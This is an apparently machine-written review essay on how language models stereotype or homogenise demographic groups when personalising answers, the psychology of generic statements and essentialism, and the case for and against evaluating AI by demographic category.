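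Exaggerated differences between groups are better evidence of a stereotype than homogenisation is. A cautious forecaster who guesses each group's median reproduces the real differences exactly, so the ratio of predicted to real differences is 1. Zhong and colleagues found ratios of about 1.4 to 1.8 for QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen2.5 models, which cautious guessing can't explain. Llama 3.1 70B was close to accurate at 1.03. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest homogenisation rate, but it slightly understated the differences between groups, with a ratio of 0.95, so its answers look more like cautious forecasts than stereotypes.

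With profiles, Qwen2.5 7B's alignment fell from 0.599 to 0.550, yet its homogenisation rate was 69.4%. This combination proves that compression can occur without any gain in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also take it as proof that models do not compress their answers in order to be accurate, but a forecaster trying to be accurate would produce the same result if it had mistaken beliefs about groups. The model also exaggerated group differences by about 40%. The permutation test was significant for only three of the six attributes, so much of this model's compression may have been towards moderate answers in general.

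Zhong and colleagues define stereotyping as applying a group's typical features to individuals regardless of evidence about them. In the profile condition, the models had no such evidence to disregard. But a user who disagrees with most people of the same age and education will still get answers that suit those people better. A model can avoid this only if it has information about the individual beyond the profile.

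### Conversations in place of profiles

Zhong and colleagues see dialogue as a partial solution. Giving models a conversation instead of a profile reduced the average homogenisation rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate fell for every model. They suggest that a short list of attributes triggers a group prototype, while a conversation surrounds the same attributes with details about the individual.

However, the details in these conversations were invented. GPT-5 played the user, based on the respondent's demographic profile, and a smaller model played the chatbot. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The real respondent had the same age and job but never asked that question. Invented details can make a model's answers less typical of the group, but they give it no reliable information about what the respondent thinks.

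The alignment scores fit this explanation. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, had lower alignment after a conversation on either topic than with no information. The three models with the highest alignment after a conversation also had the three highest homogenisation rates. GPT-5.1's rate was 32%, so its answers were usually less typical of the group than the respondents' own, and they had moved away from the group without getting closer to the person.

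The length of the conversation affected models differently. On career advice, GPT-5.1's rate was 85% after one turn, 81% after three and 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70%. Longer conversations contained more words about demographics, so a lack of demographic information does not explain the drop. The instructions might explain some of the difference between profiles and conversations, because models were told to adopt the user's perspective in the dialogue prompt but to tailor an answer to the user in the profile prompt.

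Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations from PRISM. In three of the four models tested, answers were significantly further from the group's average after a real conversation than after a profile. For GPT-5.1, the distance rose from 1.78 to 1.98. The effect is therefore not limited to invented users. But Zhong and colleagues measured only distance from the group's average, not from these users' own values, so the result does not establish that the models understood them better. Users also give unintended cues in real conversations, which can change answers in unwanted ways.

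### Values inferred from earlier ratings

A person's past judgements of similar things are a more direct source of information. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's earlier ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. One of these value profiles includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Focus on intent rather than impact". They then trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the description, and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

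The table shows how often the second model predicted the person's exact answer in three of the study's six datasets.

| What the model received | Political opinions | Hate speech | Chatbot safety (DICES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 52.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| Demographics | 61.0% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Demographics and value profile | 62.4% | 75.0% | 75.4% |
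| The earlier ratings themselves | 62.3% | 76.3% | 77.0% |

On hate speech and chatbot safety, demographics barely helped, while value profiles raised accuracy by about four percentage points. On political opinions, demographics did slightly better than value profiles, but nearly all of their advantage came from attributes close to values. Political ideology alone gave an accuracy of 59.2%, while race, sex, education and income each gave 52.5% or less, barely better than having no information about the user.

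Sorensen and colleagues also measured how much useful information survives when a description replaces the ratings. They used the average penalty for the probability the model gave to each real answer, the same kind of penalty that developers use in pretraining. For political opinions, it was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with value profiles and 0.829 with the ratings themselves:

share preserved = (0.987 − 0.870) ÷ (0.987 − 0.829) = 0.74

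The share was above 70% in all four of the larger datasets, but this depended on a capable model writing the profiles. On chatbot safety, profiles written by two smaller models led to slightly worse predictions than having no information.

The researchers also used the value profiles to group people without demographic data. For chatbot safety, they sorted raters into two types, one very tolerant of offensive language and the other sensitive to open hostility. These two types predicted ratings about as well as individual profiles did. When they used four types, each type had much the same demographic mix. On political opinions, the types largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives. Categories based on values therefore match familiar social groups only when those groups really differ.

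The study did not measure the variation within demographic groups. Its closest test simulated people with different value profiles to predict which texts raters would disagree about. The predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in agreement, although the measured agreement was itself noisy, with about five raters per text.

### Interviews with real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave models far more information. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life story, family, work and views on society. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated these two weeks later. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 tries to answer as each person, using different parts of this material.

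The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The researchers removed questions that closely duplicated the interview, and they never gave the model the answer it had to predict.

| Basis for the predictions | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
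| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using demographics was only 1.1 percentage points better than giving everyone the same answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic result and people's consistency with their own answers.

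This information also made the simulated answers more varied. Their spread was 70% of the spread in real answers with demographics and 87% with interviews and surveys. Accuracy and variety rose together, as one would expect if the simulations reflected something true about each individual. This is much stronger evidence of individual adaptation than the lower homogenisation after Zhong and colleagues' invented conversations.

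A further test measured whether the simulations reflected particular people. Given only a person's demographics, the model matched that person's answers 61% of the time, but matched the answers it gave with no person specified 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 73% and 64%. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted education groups also shrank, from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The simulations still tied political attitudes too closely to ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants and 0.57 in simulations based on demographics alone.

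In the economic games, however, where participants could win real money, predictions based on interviews and surveys were no better than those based on demographics. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported less encouraging results overall. Its simulations of real individuals were only modestly more accurate than the model's generic answers, and the simulated answers correlated weakly with people's own (0.20 on average). Park and colleagues used different material, questions and models, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which of these differences made their simulations better. Several of them have a financial interest in companies that sell simulations of people, although they collected the data before those companies existed.

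### Life histories

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, used life histories instead of interviews. The histories came from 100 people who had taken part in all fifteen rounds of Understanding Society, a British survey repeated with the same people about once a year. Software turned their answers about work, health, family and money into statements such as "You have never had trouble falling asleep or staying asleep".

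The LifeMem method stores this information in a searchable list of events and adds the five most relevant events to each prompt. It also stores the information in a small set of extra parameters, which it trains for each person and updates after every round of the survey. The test questions were not part of the histories.

The researchers measured variation by calculating how often two members of the same demographic group gave different answers, both among real people and among their simulated counterparts. The table gives the average gap between these two rates, so lower is better.

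| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| Demographics | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Demographics and an instruction not to stereotype | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| An invented life story based on demographics | 0.354 | 0.327 | 0.318 |
| Demographics and events from other people's lives | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
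| Demographics and relevant events from the person's life | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

With no information, all the simulated people gave identical answers, so the first row shows how often real members of a group disagree, about 56% of the time. If simulated people's answers were always less varied than real people's, two simulated members of a group disagreed about 21% of the time when Qwen3.5 received demographics and 30% with LifeMem. LifeMem helped, but most of the variety missing with demographics was still missing. Telling the models not to stereotype made two models' answers more uniform and hardly changed the third's.

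Events from other people's lives produced between a third and nearly half of LifeMem's reduction in the gap, so some of the improvement did not depend on information about the person being simulated. Invented personas can similarly make answers more varied without making them more realistic. Relevant events from the person's own life did better than borrowed ones in all three models, so the content mattered too. LifeMem also brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one, but the study reports no accuracy score for individuals, so it cannot show whether each simulated person resembles their real counterpart.

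The title's "identity essentialism" refers to answers that vary too little within groups and separate the groups too clearly. In a preliminary test, World Values Survey respondents from three socioeconomic groups overlapped almost completely, while a model's simulations of them formed more distinct clusters. Predicting answers close to each group's average would also produce distinct clusters, so this pattern is weak evidence that a model represents group members as sharing a fixed nature.

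### Effort and privacy

A user can fill in a demographic profile in less than a minute, and using their earlier conversations takes no extra effort. A value profile requires some ratings first, but not many. When Sorensen and colleagues gave the model eight of a person's raw ratings, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of what it achieved with the full set.

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A two-hour interview is too long for most chatbot users, but a shorter one might be enough. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. LifeMem needs years of survey answers, which almost no developer has for its users.

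The information most useful for adapting answers to a person also reveals the most about them. Park and colleagues' interviews covered subjects such as arrests in the family, and the team has not released the transcripts or the simulations based on them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues withheld the parameters trained on each person's data because these might encode private details. They also advise against using the simulated people for important decisions about individuals.

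Value profiles can reveal beliefs that a person may never have chosen to disclose, and the inferred beliefs may be wrong, because different values can explain the same ratings and the model's instructions for writing the profiles allowed it to speculate. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people can at least read and edit a written profile, or write their own. A user who finds "High tolerance for offensive language" in a profile can delete it, which is much harder to do with an unstated assumption that a model makes from the user's age.

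## How talk about group differences produces essentialist beliefs

People often describe group differences with generic statements, such as "women value flexibility", which make a claim about a kind without stating a quantity. Generics are hard to disprove because they tolerate exceptions. Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) point out in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?* that people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although most mosquitoes don't, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Psychologists have tested whether hearing generics leads people to essentialise a group.

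### The Zarpie experiments

Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) ran the most influential test of whether generic language produces essentialist beliefs. They invented a group called Zarpies so that participants would have no existing beliefs about it. Some four-year-olds and adults heard generic sentences about the group ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), and others heard specific ones ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"). The study then measured how participants explained the group's properties, whether they thought Zarpies' children would inherit them, and whether they expected other Zarpies to share them. Both children and adults developed more essentialist beliefs after hearing generic sentences.

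In a further experiment, Rhodes and colleagues led some parents to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies, then recorded them talking about the group with their children. These parents used more generics than other parents. Together, the experiments suggest that parents can pass on essentialist beliefs without stating them. However, the last experiment measured only what the parents said, so the evidence that their speech affects children's beliefs comes from the earlier experiments.

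Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes (2021) tested 204 children and found that generics affected only some aspects of essentialism. Generics strengthened the beliefs that a group's properties have causes inside its members and that the group's boundaries are inflexible.

### Generics with a social cause

A generic describes a pattern without explaining it. Someone who says that women leave their jobs after having children may think this is in women's nature, or may be complaining about the lack of paid leave. In *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism*, Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo tested whether children would adopt the second kind of explanation if they had the information to do so.

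In one study, 223 children aged three to eight learned about two invented groups, the Zarpies and the Lollies. Some children heard only generic statements about the groups. Others heard the same statements and also learned that Zarpies live among giants and Lollies among elves, which explained, for example, why Zarpies look up as they walk, to spot the giants, and Lollies look down, to avoid stepping on elves. The remaining children heard statements about specific individuals.

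The experimenter then asked about new habits, such as why Zarpies paint sparkling stripes on their hair. An answer counted as internal if it mentioned something like a preference, and as structural if it mentioned the surroundings ("so that the giants see them"). Compared with hearing plain generics, knowing about the giants and elves lowered the odds of an internal explanation by 73% among younger children and 93% among older ones. If 80% of children gave an internal explanation after plain generics, about 52% of the younger children and 22% of the older ones would do so when they knew the social cause.

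Children also predicted how a baby born to a Zarpie but raised by a Lollie would turn out. Those who knew about the giants and elves were less likely to expect the baby to take after its birth mother.

The same study provides evidence against a strong effect of generics. Children who heard plain generics gave internal explanations about as often as those who heard specific sentences, and they were no more likely to expect the baby to take after its birth mother. The original Zarpie result did not reappear on either measure. The scoring may partly explain the first result, because "she likes it" counted as an internal explanation even though liking something doesn't require a group essence, but it cannot explain the result for the baby. Perhaps hearing about two contrasting groups was enough to make children think of them as different kinds of people, whichever sentences they heard.

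Generic statements about a group made children expect more of its members to share a new property, with or without a social cause. Vasilyeva and colleagues argue, much as Hamilton does, that this expectation is poor evidence of essentialism, because people who live under the same conditions also tend to be alike.

The effect of generics also depends on the type of property they describe. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, gave 240 American children aged four to nine generics about an invented group's biological or cultural properties. Children of all ages concluded that the properties were not accidental. The four- and five-year-olds attributed them to socialisation, while older children inferred either an essence or socialisation, depending on the type of property. Values and opinions resemble the cultural properties more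 than the biological ones, so generics about them may be less likely to lead people to infer an essence.

### Counter-stereotypical generics

If the form of generic statements encourages essentialism, well-meant ones could encourage it too. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benítez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about a picture book with their children, aged three to five. They then measured whether the children thought that gender-linked traits are innate and that gender is stable over time.

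Children whose parents phrased a larger share of their talk about gender as generics held stronger essentialist beliefs about gender. In the study's supplementary analyses, this was true of neutral and counter-stereotypical generics.

| Type of generic | Example | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-stereotypical | "Girls play football!" | 8.04 | 2.82 to 13.3 |
| Stereotypical | "Boys don't wear nail polish!" | 4.04 | −0.72 to 8.8 |
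| Neutral | "Moms eat breakfast" | 1.36 | 0.30 to 2.42 |

The intervals in the first two rows overlap heavily, so the table is not evidence that "girls play football" does more harm than a stereotype. Both estimates are imprecise because parents used few generics of either kind, about one per conversation.

The study is also correlational. Parents who essentialise gender may both use more generics and influence their children in other ways, such as through the toys they buy. The result depends on which generics are counted. The total number a parent used was unrelated to the children's beliefs about innateness or stability, but the number of counter-stereotypical generics predicted a combined measure of the two.

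Children whose parents more often referred to particular people by gender ("That's a daddy") tended to essentialise gender less. Benítez and colleagues therefore suggest praising a particular girl's football rather than saying that girls are good at football too. About 59% of the parents' generic statements that went against gender stereotypes contained a hedge such as "can" or "sometimes", compared with 25% of those that matched stereotypes. A hedged statement such as "Girls can play football" may imply that football is normally for boys.

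### From a percentage to a generic

Careful researchers report percentages and averages instead of generics, but readers may still remember the findings as generics. Peters and Ojea Quintana cite experiments in which people often misremembered statements with quantities this way. In others they cite, people accepted a generic from evidence about a few members of a group, yet took it to apply to every member. Scientists also use generics themselves, and two reviews of academic writing found them in roughly 70% to 90% of articles.

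In alignment research, a generic can easily replace a more limited result. "Muslims disagree with AI" would be a short, memorable summary of the gap that Wightman and colleagues found, but it omits that the gap is small, that a few topics may account for much of it, and that Muslims differ from one another.

A statement about one group can also change beliefs about another. Someone who hears that boys like football may conclude that girls don't. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Kelsey Moty and Marjorie Rhodes with 287 children aged four to six. Children who heard a generic statement about one group drew conclusions about a group the speaker had not mentioned.

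The order of a comparison also matters. *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math* (Chestnut and Markman, 2018) argues that the sentence in its title implies that boys are probably better, because it makes boys the standard for girls. An evaluation that reports whether a model serves Black users as well as White users has the same structure. Reporting each group's result against the overall average would avoid making one group the standard.

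### How adults respond to published disparities

Alignment reports usually give adults statistics about real groups, which is quite different from telling a child about the fictional Zarpies. Experiments on racial disparities in prisons and health are a closer parallel, but they mostly measured support for policies rather than essentialist beliefs.

*Racial Disparities in Incarceration* (Hetey and Eberhardt, 2014) describes an experiment in which 62 White Californian voters watched a video of 80 prisoners' photographs. Black prisoners made up 25% of the photographs in one version and 45% in the other. The voters could then sign a real petition to soften the state's three-strikes law, which imposed sentences of 25 years to life for a third felony. Voters in both groups thought the law was too harsh, but 15 of the 29 who saw fewer Black prisoners signed (52%), compared with 9 of the 33 who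 saw more (27%).

This result only just reached statistical significance, and would not have if one fewer person in the first group had signed. In a second experiment, which provides better evidence, Hetey and Eberhardt told 164 White New Yorkers that either 40% or 60% of the state's prisoners were Black. When asked about a petition to end the police's stop-and-frisk programme, 33% of those given the lower figure said they would have signed, compared with 12% of those given the higher one. Those given the higher figure were also more worried about crime, which statistically explained part of the difference.

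Seeing a larger racial disparity in imprisonment made people less willing to change policies that contribute to it. Essentialism is one possible reason, since people who think Black Americans are criminal by nature may see a high imprisonment rate as justified. But neither experiment measured such beliefs, and fear of crime could have the same effect without them. Everyone in both experiments saw some disparity, so the results do not show what would happen if nobody published the figures.

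During the Covid-19 pandemic, Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022), in *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, compared White Americans who read about the disparities with those who did not. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that those who read about them were less afraid of the virus and less supportive of precautions. Participants given an article that also explained the systemic inequalities behind the disparities were the least concerned.

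This is consistent with the finding that a social cause reduces essentialism, because the two studies measured different things. A reader can accept that crowded housing and poor access to doctors explain the disparity, and still feel safer on learning that the virus mostly harms other people. Skinner-Dorkenoo's explanation is that people worry less when a problem doesn't affect their own group. Similarly, customers who learn from an alignment report that a chatbot mainly fails poorer or less educated people may care less whether the company fixes it.

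Other studies suggest that responses depend on the reader. In a nationally representative sample of 591 White Americans, Stephens-Dougan (2022) found that information about Covid-19 disparities led racially prejudiced people to respond negatively to safety precautions. *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?* describes a study by Harell and Lieberman in which such information lowered support for public health measures among White Americans with racially biased views but raised it among those with less bias. An average over all readers could hide both effects.

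Members of the affected group may also use information about group differences to protect themselves. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, Dunham, Lieberman and Snell (2016) surveyed 1,946 White and African American participants and found some evidence that African Americans reported a higher risk of infection after reading about racial differences in disease. A user who learns that a model often misjudges requests written in African American English could likewise check its answers more carefully or choose another product.

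### Generics in models' answers

Language models also write generics. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do, using 376,350 questions from 57 Reddit communities associated with seven countries. Three small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families answered each question, and a larger Llama model then judged whether each answer attributed a lasting trait to a whole group.

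The judge labelled at most 15% of any model's answers as "generalising". Two people who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with 71% of the "generalising" labels and at least 98% of the others. At those error rates, a labelled share of 15% would mean a true share of about 11% or 12%. Ministral generalised most and Llama least in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic that the researchers compared. Answers written from an insider's point of view were about as likely to generalise as other answers, so making a model sound like a member of a community would probably not stop it from generalising.

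For comparison, Peters and Ojea Quintana found generics in 22% of about 1.1 million tweets about political, gender or ethnic groups. Tweets with generics also received more likes and retweets. The two percentages do not show that models generalise less than people, because every tweet in the sample mentioned a group, while many of the Reddit questions gave a model no reason to mention one. A chatbot's answer is also usually much longer than a tweet, which gives it more room for a generic.

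Models may also read too much into generics. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) cites research in which language models mistakenly treated a generic with known exceptions as though it applied to every member of the category, as people often do. A model could therefore turn a loose statement in its training text into a stronger one in its answer.

The evidence is uneven for the three claims that connect a model's output to a reader's beliefs. The first is that models write generalising statements about groups, which Pawar and colleagues have measured. The second is that generics can make people essentialise a group. Psychologists have tested this with mixed results, mostly using children, invented groups and human speakers. The third is that adults who read a model's statements about real groups come to essentialise those groups more. No published experiment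 appears to have tested this, or whether reading reports on how well models fit different groups has the same effect.

The effect on these readers could be smaller than in the Zarpie experiments, because adults already have beliefs about women or Muslims that one more sentence is unlikely to change. But it could also accumulate, since regular chatbot users read many answers. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read answers with or without generics over several weeks, then asking them the kind of questions about causes and inheritance that psychologists ask about Zarpies.

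### Replies to essentialist statements

Language models can also write replies to essentialist statements. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, built a system that produced five kinds of reply, using GPT-3 to find examples. For the stereotype that Scots are drunkards, the replies would take these forms:

- *Individuals.* Name particular Scots who are not drunkards.
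- *Subgroups.* Name kinds of Scots who are not, such as Scottish babies.
- *Another group.* Point out that Americans can also be drunkards.
- *Everyone.* Point out that lots of people can be drunkards.
- *Tolerance.* State that all groups of people deserve tolerance.

Allaway and colleagues showed crowdworkers 227 offensive posts, the stereotypes these implied, or both, and asked them to choose the replies they would use as content moderators. The crowdworkers chose the "lots of people" kind of reply most often, and the individual and subgroup kinds least often. Many of the system's examples were wrong, including one that listed Michael Jackson as an Ethiopian. But the order of popularity stayed the same when the researchers excluded replies that the crowdworkers had marked as incorrect.

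They suggest that pointing out exceptions fails because people treat an individual who doesn't fit a stereotype as a special case and keep the stereotype. Benítez and colleagues recommend talking about individuals, which seems to conflict with this, but their advice concerns children who are still forming their beliefs. The crowdworkers were responding to stereotypes that somebody had already expressed. Neither study tested whether the recommended wording changes anyone's beliefs. The crowdworkers' choices show which replies they preferred to send, and those replies may not persuade people.

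"Americans can also be drunkards" challenges the idea that drunkenness is distinctive of Scots, but it is a hedged generic about a second group, so it still describes people by nationality. Saying "lots of people" instead avoids this problem.

Other common replies work only for some stereotypes. Vasilyeva and colleagues note that asking what percentage of Muslims commit terrorist acts is effective because the percentage is tiny. The same kind of question does little against a generic that describes a real and common pattern, such as women leaving work after having children more often than men do. Denying that pattern makes the speaker look misinformed, and giving the exact percentage leaves listeners to supply their own explanation. Most gaps in alignment research are like this, because they are real differences between averages.

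None of the five replies included a cause. A reply could, for example, state that more women than men leave work after having children because many employers offer little paid leave. The results with giants and elves suggest that stating a cause like this could weaken an essentialist reading. The Covid-19 results suggest that it could also make some readers care less about the problem, so a test of such replies would need to measure both effects.

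## Arguments for and against evaluating by demographic category

Most critics of sorting people by race, gender or country object to particular ways of using these categories, and their arguments differ enough to need separate replies. They don't call for researchers to abandon the categories, although that might be better if statements about groups can encourage essentialist beliefs.

### Race as a fixed attribute

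Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to datasets that record race as though it were a blood type. Their argument has roughly this structure:

1. A person's race depends on how other people and institutions classify and treat them, and these classifications change.
2. Studies record race as a fixed attribute that belongs to the person.
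3. When a study links a bad outcome to such an attribute, readers tend to assume that the attribute caused it.
4. The study therefore draws attention away from how people are treated and makes race look natural.

The history of the US census supports the first premise. Until 1960, interviewers decided each person's race, and after that people reported their own. A government directive set five standard groups in 1977, and a revision in 1997 let people choose more than one. An individual's recorded race can change too. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to "darken" themselves in later surveys. The effect of unemployment on recorded race could therefore explain part of a link between race and unemployment.

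The second premise also holds for much of the field. In the field's best-known dispute, journalists reported that software used by American courts gave Black defendants high risk scores more often than White ones. The journalists relied on a Florida county's records, and one of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. The third premise is less certain because the experiments on how readers respond to group differences gave mixed results.

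Hanna and colleagues reject a proposal to drop race in favour of groups that software finds in data on residential segregation, because race affects how people are treated whether or not a dataset records it. People would also interpret the new groups as races. The same could happen to the types that Sorensen and colleagues derived from people's values, if those types matched familiar groups.

They recommend studying racism instead of race. A survey of predictive policing, for example, found that nine of thirteen jurisdictions had used data from periods when their police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or illegal practices. That was a serious problem regardless of the software's outputs. Studying racism directly works well when researchers already suspect a particular cause. They often don't have one in mind when they evaluate a chatbot, and a comparison between groups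 may be the first sign of something to explain.

### Race and sex as causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the usual way of modelling discrimination is based on a mistaken view of what race and sex are. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women had more often applied to departments with few places relative to the number of applicants.

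Researchers often draw the effect of sex on admission as a diagram, with one arrow running directly from sex to admission and another path running through the choice of department. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats only the direct arrow as discrimination. To measure it, researchers must imagine changing an applicant's sex while everything else in the diagram keeps its meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare treating sex as a cause of the association of mathematics with men to treating Catholicism as a cause of going to Sunday Mass. Sunday Mass is part of what makes the religion Catholicism. If the two were separate, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and Catholicism would still be the same religion with the same effects. In their view, this association is likewise part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of it.

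Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, restate the argument for race:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. A causal model can include race as a cause only if researchers could, at least in theory, change it separately from everything else in the model.
3. Race partly consists of other things in the model, such as names and schooling, so they could not.
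4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

This would undermine audits, which change a name or a label and attribute any resulting difference to race. Mossé and colleagues reply with the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, the object's being crimson and its being red are both causes, even though nobody can turn the object blue without also changing the crimson. Race could be a cause in the same way, as a summary of details such as appearance, ancestry, names and social position, and changing the name on a résumé changes one of those details.

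The reply depends on a condition that Mossé and colleagues state: different ways of making the same change must have roughly the same effect. For example, a bird that pecks at crimson but ignores scarlet is not responding to red. Language models often fail this condition, since different cues to the same race can shift their answers in opposite directions. A conclusion about race therefore requires testing several cues and finding that they have similar effects.

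### Countries as cultures

Critics of cultural benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions about different cultures, make a similar argument about nationality:

1. Cultures vary within countries, cross borders and change over time.
2. Many benchmarks give each country one fixed set of correct answers.
3. A high score therefore shows that a model can reproduce an accepted description of a country, and not that it can respond well to the people who live there.

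*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveys 57 papers on culture and language technology. Nationality defined the groups in 36% of them, and in 28% the researchers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies six prominent benchmarks that treat countries as cultures, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) describes a survey of 105 benchmarks, which found that they concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

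Zhou and colleagues also question where the "correct" answers come from. Some researchers collect cultural facts from online discussions, such as that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". But these discussions mostly record beliefs about a group rather than the group's habits, and such beliefs can persist after the facts change. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. A model could therefore get full marks for repeating the old description.

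Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that cultural alignment exists only in particular interactions, when an answer fits what a user meant, and is not a property of a model. On this view, a single score for a whole culture has no clear meaning. They recommend feedback from users and close observation of real conversations. Their argument is a good reason to change what researchers measure, but it doesn't rule out comparing groups. If users from two countries judge their own conversations, a researcher can still count how often each group got an answer that didn't fit what they meant.

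The first premise is also less damaging to national comparisons than it seems. Among value researchers, Fischer and Schwartz, who stress the variation within countries, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend nations as cultural units, can both be right, because individuals and averages behave differently. Suppose country explains 10% of the variation in how much people value tradition. The other 90% lies within countries, so nationality is a poor guide to any one person. In averages of 100 randomly chosen residents, however, most individual differences cancel out, and the variation within countries shrinks to a hundredth of its former size. The share of the variation in these averages that country explains is

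0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90/100) = 0.92

National averages can therefore differ reliably even though each country contains nearly the full range of views. Regions, languages or religions might produce equally reliable averages, so this doesn't prove that the nation is the right unit. A better test is whether farmers in one country resemble their own country's city dwellers more than farmers elsewhere. In the European survey, the gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences in their social composition, which suggests that the country itself matters.

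AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues accept that nationality remains useful as "one layer among many", for instance when regulations differ. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing categories to suit the product. For a health chatbot, how well users understand medical terms may matter more than their nationality and be easier for developers to address.

### Scores based on a group's average

Another objection concerns the way researchers score answers:

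1. A score that compares a model with a group's average is highest when the model gives the average answer.
2. Developers adjust models to raise their scores.
3. A model that gives every member the average answer treats people who disagree as though they agreed.
4. Such scores therefore encourage developers to make models that treat all members of a group alike.

The first premise follows from arithmetic. If a group's average on a five-point scale is 3, a model that correctly predicts one member's 5 loses marks, while a model that always answers 3 gets a perfect score. Scoring against the majority vote has the same effect. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues identify six benchmarks that assume people in a culture agree. If 55% of raters call a remark rude, a model that agrees with the other 45% counts as wrong on these benchmarks. The second premise remains an assumption, because the researchers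 examined the benchmarks and not the effects on models in use.

Researchers can avoid the problem and still use demographic categories. They can first score the model against each person's own answer, so that it gets credit for answering 5 when that person answered 5, and only then average the scores within each group. The averages show whether the model does worse for one group than another.

When the aim is to simulate a population, there may be no individual answers to predict, so researchers compare the spread of answers instead. This does not reward a model for giving everyone in a group the same answer, but it can miss how answers to different questions are related. Suppose the half of a group that supports a larger role for religion is also the half that supports stricter divorce laws. A model that reproduces both percentages but generates the two answers independently will give half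 of its simulated people one view without the other, which is true of no real member.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* used World Values Survey questions to compare persona prompting with training a model on text from particular demographic groups. The trained model matched the spread of answers better but was worse at reproducing the correlations between answers, and neither method reproduced them faithfully. Researchers who claim that a model represents a group therefore need to check which views people hold together, as well as how common each view is.

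### What categories make visible

The most important argument for evaluating by demographic category is that overall results can improve while service for some people gets worse. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users belong to a majority and 10% to a minority. An update raises the share of good answers by one percentage point for the majority and lowers it by five points for the minority. The overall share rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4 points. Without separate figures, the company would count the update as a success. Users could not correct the mistake, because someone who gets a bad answer cannot know what answers other people received.

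People also need categories to demand better treatment. Hanna and colleagues describe how the American census changed after the 1950 count missed many non-White residents and pressure from the civil rights movement grew. The count determines how many representatives each state gets, so the people it missed lost political power. They could show this only with figures by race. American employment law prohibits unfavourable treatment "because of" sex or race, and a worker cannot prove such treatment without referring to the category involved.

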